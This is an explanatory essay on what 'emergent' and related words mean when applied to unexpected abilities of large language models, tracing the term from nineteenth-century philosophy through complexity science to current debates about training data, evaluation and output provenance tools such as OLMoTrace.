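# Words for unexpected AI capabilities and how people understand them

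## How AI systems come to do things nobody specified

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can translate between languages, write computer programs and solve mathematics problems, although nobody wrote instructions for these tasks. Some of their abilities surprise even the companies that develop them. An unexpected capability is one that a system's developers, or some other specified group, did not forecast. Researchers often call such capabilities "emergent", a word that other sciences apply to wholes whose behaviour is hard to work out from their parts. The word also has several narrower meanings in AI research, and people outside the field tend to read meanings into it that no researcher intended.

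### Written rules and trained networks

Programmers who build income tax software turn the tax code into instructions, one rule at a time, such as applying a certain rate to income above a threshold. When a total comes out wrong, someone can step through the instructions to find the faulty one. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, treats this traceability as the difference between the older "symbolic" approach to AI and neural networks. In an explainer on emergent abilities, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares such software to a car. A mechanic can replace a failed part with an identical one, and many people know how the parts combine. Such programs still surprise their makers, but computer scientists have usually classed these surprises as bugs.

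A language model has no comparable list of rules. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. People choose the network's structure, the data, and the training objective (the score that training should improve), but they do not choose the parameters. Those start out random. An automatic procedure called backpropagation works out how a small change to each one would affect the score, and the training software repeatedly adjusts them all slightly to improve it.

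Language models are usually first trained to predict the next "token", which is a word or a fragment of one. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the network's numbers to lower the average penalty over an enormous body of text. The formula doesn't mention grammar or facts about the world. Yet trained models handle the fact that apples grow on trees and the rule that the verb "bring" requires an object, two examples from CSET that nobody entered by hand. Both make text easier to predict. Researchers call this adjustment of numbers "learning", but the word doesn't imply that the network studies or intends anything.

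The developers end up with a file of numbers that look about as random as the ones they began with. Havlík quotes researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, who say they understand the arithmetic each unit performs but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. He calls this "creation without understanding", but concedes that the phrase exaggerates somewhat, since engineers build these networks on purpose.

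### The stages of development, and how people test the result

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues).

Fine-tuning is further training that is narrower and more deliberate. Developers may give the network model answers to imitate, or they may use reinforcement learning, which rewards certain outputs and makes similar ones more likely. For example, a computer can check mathematics or code and reward only correct work. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. At this stage, people do choose abilities they want, but they still do not write the method the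 network uses to produce them.

Prompting means giving a trained model a question, instructions or worked examples as input. It can greatly change the model's answers without changing its weights.

Scale is the size of the model, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. The average prediction penalty falls smoothly as scale grows. A 2020 study that Havlík quotes found a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in scale cuts the penalty by roughly the same proportion. This pattern held across more than six orders of magnitude. Performance on particular tasks changes much less regularly with scale.

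A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. If the questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorised answers. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that success depends heavily on which examples the testers choose and how they phrase the question. Two studies it cites found more errors in counting and arithmetic when the numbers were rare in the training data.

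### Unspecified, unforecast, unnoticed

People who call an ability unexpected may mean that no designer specified it, that no developer forecast it, or that nobody noticed it until someone ran a test. An ability can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The ability to write grammatical English is unspecified, because no programmer wrote the rules of grammar into the network. But anyone who trains a system to continue English sentences expects it to gain this ability, and can check by reading a page of its output.

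Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, has run real-money forecasting competitions that provide examples of unforecast abilities. According to CSET, researchers' 2021 predictions fell dramatically short of what language models achieved on certain tasks by 2022, though the following year's predictions came much closer. Nobody stumbled on these abilities, since the forecasters already had the tasks in view, but they underestimated how fast the scores would rise. An ability that developers deliberately train for can also be unforecast if it improves more than they expected. The word "unforecast" therefore describes a forecast as much as a model, and it means little unless the reader knows who made the forecast and when.

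Arithmetic is a well-known case of an ability that went unnoticed. Asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematical tasks without further training. Bengio and colleagues report a sharp jump of this sort in the addition of large numbers. The model's weights were the same before and after someone thought of the prompt, so only the way people used it changed. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for getting a model to show an ability, whether through prompts, examples, tools or further training. The gains can be large. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a review of 16 methods for enhancing a model after pretraining. Most of them needed less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining and improved capabilities about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining would have.

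An ability can also go unnoticed even when people have foreseen it. After GPT-4 was released in 2023, researchers took almost a year to design and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks. In a RAND Corporation experiment, groups with and without access to a language model spent hundreds of hours on such plans, and the models of the time did not seem to help. If they had helped, an ability that people had worried about in advance would have gone unobserved for most of a year. The negative result does not quite settle the question, because, as CSET points out, evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

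It is sometimes hard to tell whether anyone specified an ability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at breaking into computer systems. Rathod (2026), in *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities*, quotes the company's account of those skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubts that general progress was the main cause and suspects explicit reinforcement learning instead. This is a guess, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out because developers disclose little about how they train their most advanced models.

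Whichever account is right, people had noticed the skills, and it would be a stretch to say nobody had forecast them. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023 with progressively harder tests, and performance was already rising rapidly. Its staff found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models in controlled trials where they explicitly directed it to attack and gave it network access. At most, then, nobody had specified the ability, but specialists were actively looking for it.

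### "Discovered, not designed"

Programmers design only a neural network's simple structure and the algorithm that trains it on data. They don't specify how the network should produce the desired result, and they find out what a new model can do by testing it after training. CSET describes the model's particular abilities as "discovered, not designed" in this sense. It concludes that if emergence means that the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from its parts, then every ability and internal property of a neural network is emergent.

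The argument seems right about mechanisms but less convincing about aims, at least as a description of current practice. Bengio and colleagues observe that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from fine-tuning and other work after pretraining, and from extra computation during use, rather than from larger models alone. A company that rewards a model for thousands of correct proofs has not designed how the model proves things, but it did intend the model to do proofs. "Designed" covers both choosing a goal and building the means to reach it, and CSET's claim holds for the means.

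In the broad sense, where "emergent" covers anything a neural network does that nobody wrote in, the word doesn't distinguish one ability from another. Rhyming, naming the capital of France and breaking into a computer network are all emergent, and so is the habit of inventing citations to books that do not exist. A reader who is told that one of these is emergent learns only that it belongs to a neural network, which the reader usually knew already. A writer who wants to convey that a particular ability was surprising has to say who expected what.

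*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a survey of claims about emergence, calls it "incredibly difficult" to pinpoint which capabilities of a language model are "surprising", because the models have so many interacting parameters and so much training data. Someone astonished that a model can solve a puzzle may not know that the training data included the puzzle or many like it.

### One vocabulary, two audiences

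Several other words are used alongside "emergent", each with a different meaning. Inventing citations is "unintended" because developers do not want their models to do it, even though they fully expect it. An ability is "unanticipated" if developers did not predict it, even if it is exactly what they hoped for. In some technical papers, "breakthrough" means an abrupt improvement on a task, but in ordinary speech it suggests an achievement by the researchers.

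"Phase change" comes from physics, where it describes events such as the melting of ice. One influential use of the term concerns changes during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which Olsson and colleagues examined 34 language models and found that every model with more than one layer went through an abrupt transition after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The benefit a model drew from earlier text in the same prompt rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, in units of the logarithmic penalty described above. Such a transition within one model's training differs from a contrast between small and large models, but Havlík finds that researchers often use "phase transition", "breakthrough" and "emergence" interchangeably.

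"Emergent" is the least settled of these words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines emergent abilities as those that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly past some threshold of size or computation, though it notes that other researchers dispute the suddenness. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead calls a capability emergent if it appears unexpectedly during training and would be hard to predict even for someone who knew every detail of how the developers had set up that training. The report's main text gives the example of adding large numbers, but that jump in performance came from changing the prompt after training had ended.

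Specialists can often recover the intended sense from context. Lay readers, meaning anyone without training in AI research, including most journalists and legislators, have much less background to draw on. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott suggests one reason why this gap is hard to close. People generally assume that at least somebody can understand any human artifact, and the opacity of language models conflicts with that assumption. A specialist who reads that nobody programmed a certain skill into a model learns almost nothing, since the same is true of all its skills. A reader who pictures something like the tax program will find the same sentence extraordinary, and may conclude something the specialist never said, for instance that the machine has been teaching itself.

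## What "emergence" meant before it was applied to AI

### Resultants, emergents and "natural piety"

Historians usually credit George Henry Lewes, an English philosopher and critic, with introducing "emergent" as a technical term in the 1870s. He contrasted emergents with "resultants", and water became the stock example. Its weight is a resultant because it is the sum of the weights of the hydrogen and the oxygen. Philosophers considered its transparency and power to quench thirst emergent because they saw no way to work these out from the two gases.

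Over the following decades a group of philosophers, the "British emergentists", built a general view of nature on this contrast. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their central question was whether life, mind and chemical bonding had a physical explanation. The question was reasonable, since physicists had no workable theory of the chemical bond until the late 1920s. C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that chemists could learn the properties of silver chloride only by examining silver chloride itself, even if they had studied silver, chlorine and every other compound.

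Samuel Alexander's version sounded more religious. In *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920) he described life as a new quality with its own laws of behaviour, which the investigator must accept with "natural piety" because it "admits no explanation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emergent Properties*). The phrase "natural piety" comes from Wordsworth, and Alexander was probably asking investigators to accept a brute fact rather than to worship it. He also insisted that he held "a species of the identity doctrine", which suggests that he saw a close tie between life and the physical processes beneath it. Still, readers had some reason to find a religious meaning, since Alexander treated deity as the next quality due to emerge, and C. Lloyd Morgan, who took up the phrase in *Emergent Evolution* (1923), saw God's activity behind the whole process. The association with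 religion was still present in 2006, when the philosopher David Chalmers's essay *Strong and weak emergence* appeared in a volume subtitled "the emergentist hypothesis from science to religion".

### Emergent relative to what?

In 1948 two philosophers of science, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, replied that the emergentists had mistaken a fact about human knowledge for a fact about nature. They argued that it makes sense to ask whether a property is emergent only after specifying what counts as a part and which properties of the parts an investigator may use. The volume of a wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. One property of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when it combines with oxygen, so an investigator who may use all of hydrogen's properties can deduce that water is transparent. If all properties of the parts were allowed in this way,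 nothing would ever be emergent.

Whether a property counts as emergent also depends on the theory available. If someone dips copper and zinc in sulphuric acid and joins them with a wire, a current flows, but a chemist needs a theory of batteries to predict it. Even predicting the weight of water from the weights of its atoms requires a law that weights add up, and relativity shows that this law is not exactly true.

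Hempel and Oppenheim's definition includes each of these choices. A property *W* of an object is emergent relative to a theory *T*, a part relation *Pt* and a class of attributes *G* if nobody can use *T* to deduce *W* from the *G*-attributes of the *Pt*-parts. Changing any of the three may change whether *W* is emergent, so a property that is emergent now may later stop being so. Hempel and Oppenheim answered Broad with the case of Dmitri Mendeleev, who used the periodic table in 1871 to predict an unknown element and several properties of its compounds. Chemists found the element, germanium, in 1886. Hempel and Oppenheim also thought the older doctrine did harm, since scientists who believe a phenomenon has no explanation will not look for one.

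This definition shows how much claims about AI leave out. Someone who calls a language model's skill at chess emergent has usually not said whether the parts are single units or whole layers, or which theory failed to predict the skill. The power law that researchers published in 2020 forecasts a model's average prediction error, but not its skill at chess. The skill is therefore emergent relative to that law, but it might not be relative to a better theory, even if the model stayed the same.

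The emergentists might have objected that Hempel and Oppenheim had defined a different idea. Broad claimed that some properties could never be deduced with any theory, and the 1948 definition cannot express that claim. Later philosophers gave the two ideas separate names.

### Weak and strong emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Someone with unlimited computing power who knew every fact about every particle could not work out the truths about it. If such phenomena exist, the known laws of physics are incomplete, and further basic laws must connect the levels. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew everything physical about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red.

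Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, is more critical of the idea. The version he attacks adds that the whole has a causal power over its parts that does not come from those parts. He calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and doubts that science has any use for it. He points out that its philosophical defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which were about 25 years old by then.

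Bedau defends a milder kind, weak emergence, for systems of small parts that change according to a rule under a set of outside conditions. A large-scale property of such a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule and the conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step.

His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of them are. One starting pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and throws off small shapes that move across the grid. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. The difficulty is partly one of principle, because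 no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually stabilise.

Chalmers cites Bedau with approval but defines weak emergence differently, as a matter of truths that are "unexpected" given the lower-level principles. Whether something is unexpected depends on the observer. Bedau's definition does not depend on observers, and he says that even a supercalculator would have to run the simulation, only faster. For example, someone who has watched the R pentomino many times expects it to stop at step 1,103 but still has no shortcut for deriving this.

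Bedau admits that his definition has weaknesses. His claim that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut rests on experience, because he knows of no proof. The definition also covers a great deal, perhaps even a knife's ability to slice bread. He accepts this, and says that weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception" and that most cases of it are dull.

### A flock, a tornado and a trained network

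Craig Reynolds's simulated birds of 1987 follow three rules: steer away from neighbours that are too close, match their average heading, and move toward their average position. The flock parts smoothly around an obstacle and rejoins, although no rule covers parting or rejoining. This behaviour is not strongly emergent, because the program fully determines it. Whether it is weakly emergent depends on the property. It is easy to guess from the third rule that the birds will stay together, but one probably has to run the program to learn where a particular flock will split.

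A tornado keeps its form while air streams through it, and Bedau lists it among the phenomena that seem independent of their ingredients. Deriving its path would take a simulation and a record of everything that flows in from outside, so the prediction is possible only "in principle". That makes the tornado a good candidate for weak emergence, and nothing about it suggests a missing law of physics.

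The behaviour of a trained network is not strongly emergent either. Someone who has the weights and the input can calculate the probability of every possible next token, which is what running the model does. Bedau's definition still applies if the software then picks a token at random, because he counts random events as outside conditions. The behaviour seems likely to be weakly emergent, since the quickest way to find out how a model will respond to a prompt, or what training will produce, is usually to run the model or the training. But this judgement, too, rests on experience. A researcher who works out the mechanism behind some behaviour may find a shortcut, which would show that the label was wrong for that behaviour. Whether any network could be conscious is a separate question, and skill at translation or arithmetic does not settle it.

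Readers who take "emergent ability" to mean one that even complete knowledge of the network could not explain are therefore using the strong sense of the word, when at most the weak sense applies. Philosophers have known about this misunderstanding for decades. In *Thoughts on emergence*, a post to an internet newsgroup about AI, Chalmers (1990) wrote that hardly any sophisticated person had believed in emergence in the "magical" sense since the nineteenth century, yet whenever the word comes up, "someone inevitably interprets you as meaning this".

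### "More is Different"

Most scientists who use the word today have been influenced more by the physicist Philip Anderson than by Alexander or Broad. In "More is Different", a 1972 article in *Science*, Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from those laws. He argued that large collections of particles need concepts of their own, and was particularly interested in symmetry. The laws that govern the atoms in a bar magnet favour no direction, yet the magnet as a whole points one way, so describing it requires a quantity that isn't in the basic laws. Jason Wei and colleagues drew on Anderson when they defined "emergent abilities" of language models in 2022.

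In this tradition, emergence is the collective behaviour of many interacting parts. In *Emergence*, a review by a physicist, McKenzie (2025) defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its individual parts lack. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, though a single gold atom is not. Diamond is hard and transparent while graphite is soft and black, though both consist of carbon atoms. McKenzie also reviews other features that writers have associated with emergence, such as unpredictability and sudden change, and finds that nobody has established whether any of them is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

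By this standard, as in the broad sense that CSET describes, every ability of a language model is emergent, since no single unit in the network can translate a sentence. The standard may be too broad, and Chalmers had already rejected the same definition in 1990 because filing cabinets and packs of cards would meet it. He preferred to reserve the word for cases where simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce something complex and interesting. This includes the Game of Life and "connectionist networks", as people then often called neural networks, but not a business program written in COBOL, because a programmer put in all the complexity. He also proposed a more general sense, in which a property is emergent if it was not among the designer's goals. His example was a computer system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design.

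### Surprise as a test

By the late 1990s, researchers in artificial life, who build simulated creatures and robots to study lifelike behaviour, were using "emergent" so freely that some wanted a standard for its use. In their 1999 paper *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that programmers look for the bug when a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, but when a group of simulated agents does so, researchers may record "emergent behavior" and move on without finding the cause. They quoted the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thought his colleagues often invoked the word "in an almost mystical sense". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later made a similar complaint about its use in explanations of intelligence.

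Their model was Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which avoids defining intelligence and relies on a judge's reaction. The emergence test has three conditions:

- **Design.** A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language *L1*.
- **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the global behaviour of the running system in a language *L2*.
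- **Surprise.** *L1* and *L2* are different languages, and the causal link between the programmed interactions and the observed behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

A simulated ant in their paper moves over a grid of black and white squares. On a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. On a white square, it paints the square black and turns right. After thousands of apparently disordered moves, the ant starts to build a repeating "highway" that continues indefinitely. The highway passes the test because it astonishes even observers who know the rules. A wall-following robot fails because its designer programmed it only to seek walls and avoid obstacles, and anyone who knows this can quickly see what will happen.

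The requirement that the observer know the design matters a great deal for public claims about AI. A developer's amazement at a chatbot might count, but a journalist's does not, however sincere, because the journalist does not know how the developers built and trained it.

Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied the test to neural networks that classify patterns, such as handwriting recognisers. Here *L1* describes units, connections and weights, while *L2* describes inputs and their assigned classes. The networks pass the test because even an observer who knows every weight cannot fully explain how well they handle unfamiliar patterns, or predict the result without doing the exact computation. They also count as emergent under Bedau's definition.

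According to Ronald and colleagues, Reynolds's flock of simulated birds was a clear case of emergence when he first reported it, but it "no longer passes" because computer graphics has made the technique so familiar. The program had not changed, so if they are right, a property can stop being emergent when people get used to it.

Ronald and colleagues try to limit this by distinguishing surprise that fades from surprise that lasts, depending on how hard it is for an observer to bridge the gap between the two languages. But an observer can become familiar with a behaviour without bridging that gap. An animator who has used Reynolds's program every day for years may have stopped wondering why the flock rejoins behind the obstacle, yet be no better able than a beginner to explain it. It would be better to separate getting used to a behaviour from explaining it. An explanation would remove emergence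 in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, since investigators would then have a theory that they lacked before. For Bedau, neither familiarity nor explanation removes emergence. If someone finds a shortcut, the property was never weakly emergent, and if nobody does, it remains so however familiar it becomes.

A test that depends on surprise can still be useful to engineers. Ronald and Sipper imagine a robot that evolves the ability to clear rubbish from an office and collects 72% of it. Its maker is still amazed whenever she thinks hard about it, because she cannot say how the sensors and motors produce the result. Ronald and Sipper recommend that companies review their testing especially strictly before selling such a product, and give the example of the Apple Newton, a hand-held computer whose handwriting recogniser became a joke in a national comic strip. In this use, "emergent" is a warning that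 the makers do not fully understand their product.

### A shorter description that still predicts

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that a system shows emergence only if a shorter description of it becomes available that still predicts what it will do. Their definition doesn't require the change to be sudden or surprising. Complexity scientists call the step from the detailed description to the shorter one coarse-graining. To describe water molecule by molecule, a physicist must track the position and momentum of every particle. Fluid dynamics correctly predicts the flow using only a few bulk quantities. Economists likewise predict recessions, imperfectly, from unemployment and interest rates without following every household.

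Beyond this minimum, they list five conditions and say that the word typically applies when at least some hold. They also discuss research on neural networks that might meet the conditions, but accept little of it as conclusive.

| Condition | What it requires | A candidate among neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of a generic kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description | Language models whose prediction error fell sharply as an internal representation of grammar formed |
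| Criticality | A rapid or discontinuous change, as when a liquid freezes, leads to an organisation that needs a new description | A network whose learned features reorganised just when its error peaked |
| Compression | The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work better | A model of the board inside a network that had seen only lists of moves in the game Othello |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small internal "alphabet" that encodes the regularities in its data | Units that stand for abstractions in some transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots |
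| Generalization | Abilities acquired on one task help with different tasks | Language models that continue numerical series from physical systems without further training |

They also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, complex behaviour comes from simple parts that interact in simple ways. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms fit together, not because of design or natural selection. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in large amounts of structure from surroundings that are already complex, and learning or evolution adjusts their components one by one. Emergence is possible in these systems too, but it is harder to establish because the structure may have come from outside. Researchers must therefore identify both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism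 that produces it, rather than rely on high test scores alone.

They therefore conclude that very few features of language models have much to do with emergence in any technical sense, and that "learning", "inference", "compression" and perhaps "development" describe them adequately. They reject the comparison between sudden jumps in test scores and the freezing of water. Temperature is a single quantity that an experimenter can raise or lower, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines vast numbers of interdependent words and parameters. A jump also doesn't show that anything inside the network has reorganised. Nobody would call it emergence if a half-written program did nothing useful until someone added the last loop and then worked perfectly.

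They are even stricter about "emergent intelligence". They regard doing more with less as the mark of intelligence, as when a physicist takes the inverse-square law from gravity and applies it to electricity and sound. A calculator has many capabilities, but it cannot recognize that a method from one problem suits another. They consider this kind of intelligence unproven in language models.

### The case against their verdict

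The evidence in their paper supports saying that most claims of emergence are unproven, but it doesn't support their stronger conclusion that other words will do. They compare the grammar study to a flock of birds, which is their own example of real emergence. They also write "This is an emergent capability" about the network whose features reorganised, though that network was not a language model. The Othello case remains open, since another study found that the supposed model of the board may be a large "bag of heuristics". They describe the evidence for emergent capabilities as provocative but incomplete.

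A second objection concerns training. They write that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. But their own table of emergent phenomena includes flocking, and evolution shaped birds over millions of years. They might answer that evolution selected the local habits of single birds and the flock was a by-product. But a developer could say much the same about pretraining, which never rewards translation as such. Chalmers noticed in 1990 that intelligence looks emergent if the "goal" of evolution is to copy genes, but not if the goal is to produce clever animals. He thought both descriptions were legitimate, because evolution has no real goals and people supply them. Developers do have goals, so their case is easier to settle, but only if they disclose those goals. A company may deliberately plan for a skill that is still emergent relative to the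 pretraining objective.

It is also unclear who decides what "emergence" means. The three concede that no single definition has won acceptance, and McKenzie's broader one would include every skill they exclude. Bedau defended his use of the term partly by pointing out that complexity scientists already used it that way, and AI researchers could make the same argument. It has some merit, but it helps only people who know which research community is using the word.

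The evidence from inside the networks does not yet favour the critics. Researchers at Anthropic, quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, traced how a language model produced its answers and found that a faithful account apparently needed "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in relatively simple contexts, which is close to the opposite of a short description. But a long account of the mechanism does not rule out a short one at a higher level. That paper calls everyday talk of beliefs and desires a successful theory of human behaviour, though it ignores nearly all of neuroscience. If researchers could find a few internal variables that predicted a model's answers about as well as the full calculation does, the model would meet the minimum condition, whether or not it had surprised anyone.

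## Abilities nobody trained for, and abilities learned from data

AI researchers who call an ability emergent often mean something simpler than any of the philosophers' definitions, namely that nobody trained the model to do it. Other researchers use the same word for abilities that a model did learn from its training data. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a paper for one of the main machine-learning conferences, found at least four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models:

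- a property the model has although nobody explicitly trained it for that property
- a property the model learned from its pretraining data
- a property that larger models have and smaller ones lack
- a property that appears abruptly as models grow, at a size nobody could foresee

Rogers and Luccioni say that two of the four uses of "emergence", "learned from the data" and "not trained for", are opposites, and they give an example of each. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this ability was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". By contrast, Deshpande and colleagues discussed emergence in 2023 as evidence of "the advantages of pre-training".

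The conflict partly depends on what "trained for" means. Pretraining never rewards translation as such, but the data includes translated documents from which a model can learn it. A developer who says that nobody trained the model to translate and a critic who says that it learned from examples can therefore both be right. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report a usage of "emergent" that combines these ideas. The term covers whatever develops implicitly while a model learns to predict the next token, including tasks on which nobody directly trained it.

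Rogers and Luccioni would drop the word for anything a model learned from data. They argue that such abilities are the normal result of successful training and that "learned properties" describes them well enough. Havlík would keep the word even for a network that has learned to recognise cats from pictures, because the ability belongs to the whole network and not to any single part, much as in McKenzie's definition. They may not really disagree about this example, since Havlík is describing how the network holds the ability, while Rogers and Luccioni are asking where it came from.

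### No data, or no knowledge of the data

Rogers and Luccioni then split "not trained for" into two claims. One is that the model never saw training data for the property. The other is that the data was there but the developers did not know about it.

A claim that developers did not know something is about people, so the evidence for it would be records of what they knew about their data and when. Rogers and Luccioni are critical of emergence in this sense, saying it would make training a language model "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". That is a little unfair, because developers may know that the collection contains a certain kind of text without knowing that training will turn it into a skill. In that case, they should say that they were wrong about training rather than about the data.

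The claim that no data existed is much harder to support, because a researcher would have to show that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for the model's output. This is impossible for commercial models such as ChatGPT, because the companies do not disclose the text. Even with an open collection, a search for exact wording will miss a passage that says nearly the same thing. Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2021 study of three popular question-answering benchmarks, which found that about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training portion. Those collections were far smaller than the ones used to train language models.

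Writing new test questions is of limited help, because a new question can closely resemble an old one and may itself end up in training data. Many researchers sent their trickiest questions to GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, and until spring 2023 the company could by default train on them. Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2023 study in which Bubeck and colleagues wrote new tests, checked them against public web data, and concluded that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe. At least two later studies reached the opposite conclusion.

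Rogers and Luccioni therefore knew of no evidence that any language model had an ability for which it had seen no data. They called the idea a hypothesis, "if not wishful thinking", and cited several findings against it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored better on older benchmarks than on newly released ones. Their performance also depended on how probable the words of the answer were in web text. Across 30 models, those more likely to reproduce copyrighted text also tended to be more accurate. These findings show that models depend heavily on their data, but not that every ability comes directly from it. For example, copying and accuracy might be linked only because stronger models are better at both.

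Nobody has settled what counts as data "for" an ability, and more evidence would not settle it. When a model correctly multiplies two seven-digit numbers, its training text may not include that particular problem, although it includes thousands of others and several explanations of long multiplication. Almost every correct answer to a new problem is emergent if only the exact problem counts as data, but nothing is emergent if any related text counts. Hempel and Oppenheim found the same difficulty with the properties of hydrogen, and their solution of specifying what is supposed to be missing works here too. For example, someone with access to the training text can at least begin to check whether it contains any records of chess games, but nobody can check whether it contains anything relevant to chess.

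### A chatbot that plays chess badly

Rogers and Luccioni used chess as a test case. They wrote that ChatGPT could generate moves that looked plausible but were often illegal. No programmer had given it a chess program, so someone might understandably call this ability emergent.

The claim that no data existed is easy to refute, because the web holds a vast number of game records and the training text of modern language models typically includes some. Rogers and Luccioni conclude that such moves are to be expected. The claim that the developers did not know is harder to judge from outside, since OpenAI has not published its data. But anyone collecting that much text from the web could guess that it includes chess games, so if the developers did not know, we would learn more about their lack of curiosity than about the model.

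The illegal moves suggest that the model had learned what game records look like better than it had learned the rules, though it may also have lost track of where the pieces stood. Either explanation could hold even if no data was missing.

Legal moves wouldn't prove the opposite either. Suppose the chatbot makes a sound knight move in a position that appears in no recorded game. It cannot have copied the move from a record of that position, but it may have learned how knights move from many other games. Researchers use the word "generalisation" for doing well on cases that were not in the training data. Generalisation can be impressive, and it is also what training is meant to produce.

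A direct test would be to remove every game record from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still play chess. The researchers would have to decide whether to remove chess manuals and newspaper columns too, and would have to pay for a second round of pretraining. If the new model still made legal moves, they could report that it had learned chess from written rules without seeing a game, which would be far more informative than calling the ability "emergent".

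### Tracing an output to the training text

In 2024 Rogers and Luccioni wrote that researchers did not even have a method for working out how a particular output relates to the amount and kinds of evidence in the training text. This now needs some qualification, because *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of OLMo, a family of language models. Their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes that data, which for one of the models consists of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

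The tool looks for passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. Reading through trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so the developers prepare an index in advance. It lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow, like entries in a dictionary. To find the longest match starting at a given point in the answer, the software looks up where the text from that point would belong in the list and compares it with the entries on either side. It repeats this for every point in the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the matches that are long and contain unusual words, and shows the user up to ten documents for each. The search takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens.

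In one example from Liu and colleagues, an OLMo model correctly solved a mathematics competition problem. Its solution included the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210. OLMoTrace found this calculation, word for word, in the data used to train the model after pretraining. The model had therefore been trained on the calculation, but the match doesn't show that it copied the line, because anyone who works out the answer correctly would write much the same thing.

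Liu and colleagues warn that readers should not take the documents as having a causal effect on the output, or even as supporting evidence for what the model wrote. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internal workings of models, makes a stronger claim. It describes the process as "enabling identification and attribution of memorised content", and illustrates it with a short biography of Celine Dion. One of the matching fragments, "performing at a young age and gained", could come from the biography of almost any singer, so it would be odd to say that the model had memorised it from a particular page.

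OLMoTrace can also miss copied code if its variables and functions have been renamed, because each new name interrupts the word-for-word match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on such code. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom include a changed name, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. The lack of a match is therefore only weak evidence that the training data didn't include a source.

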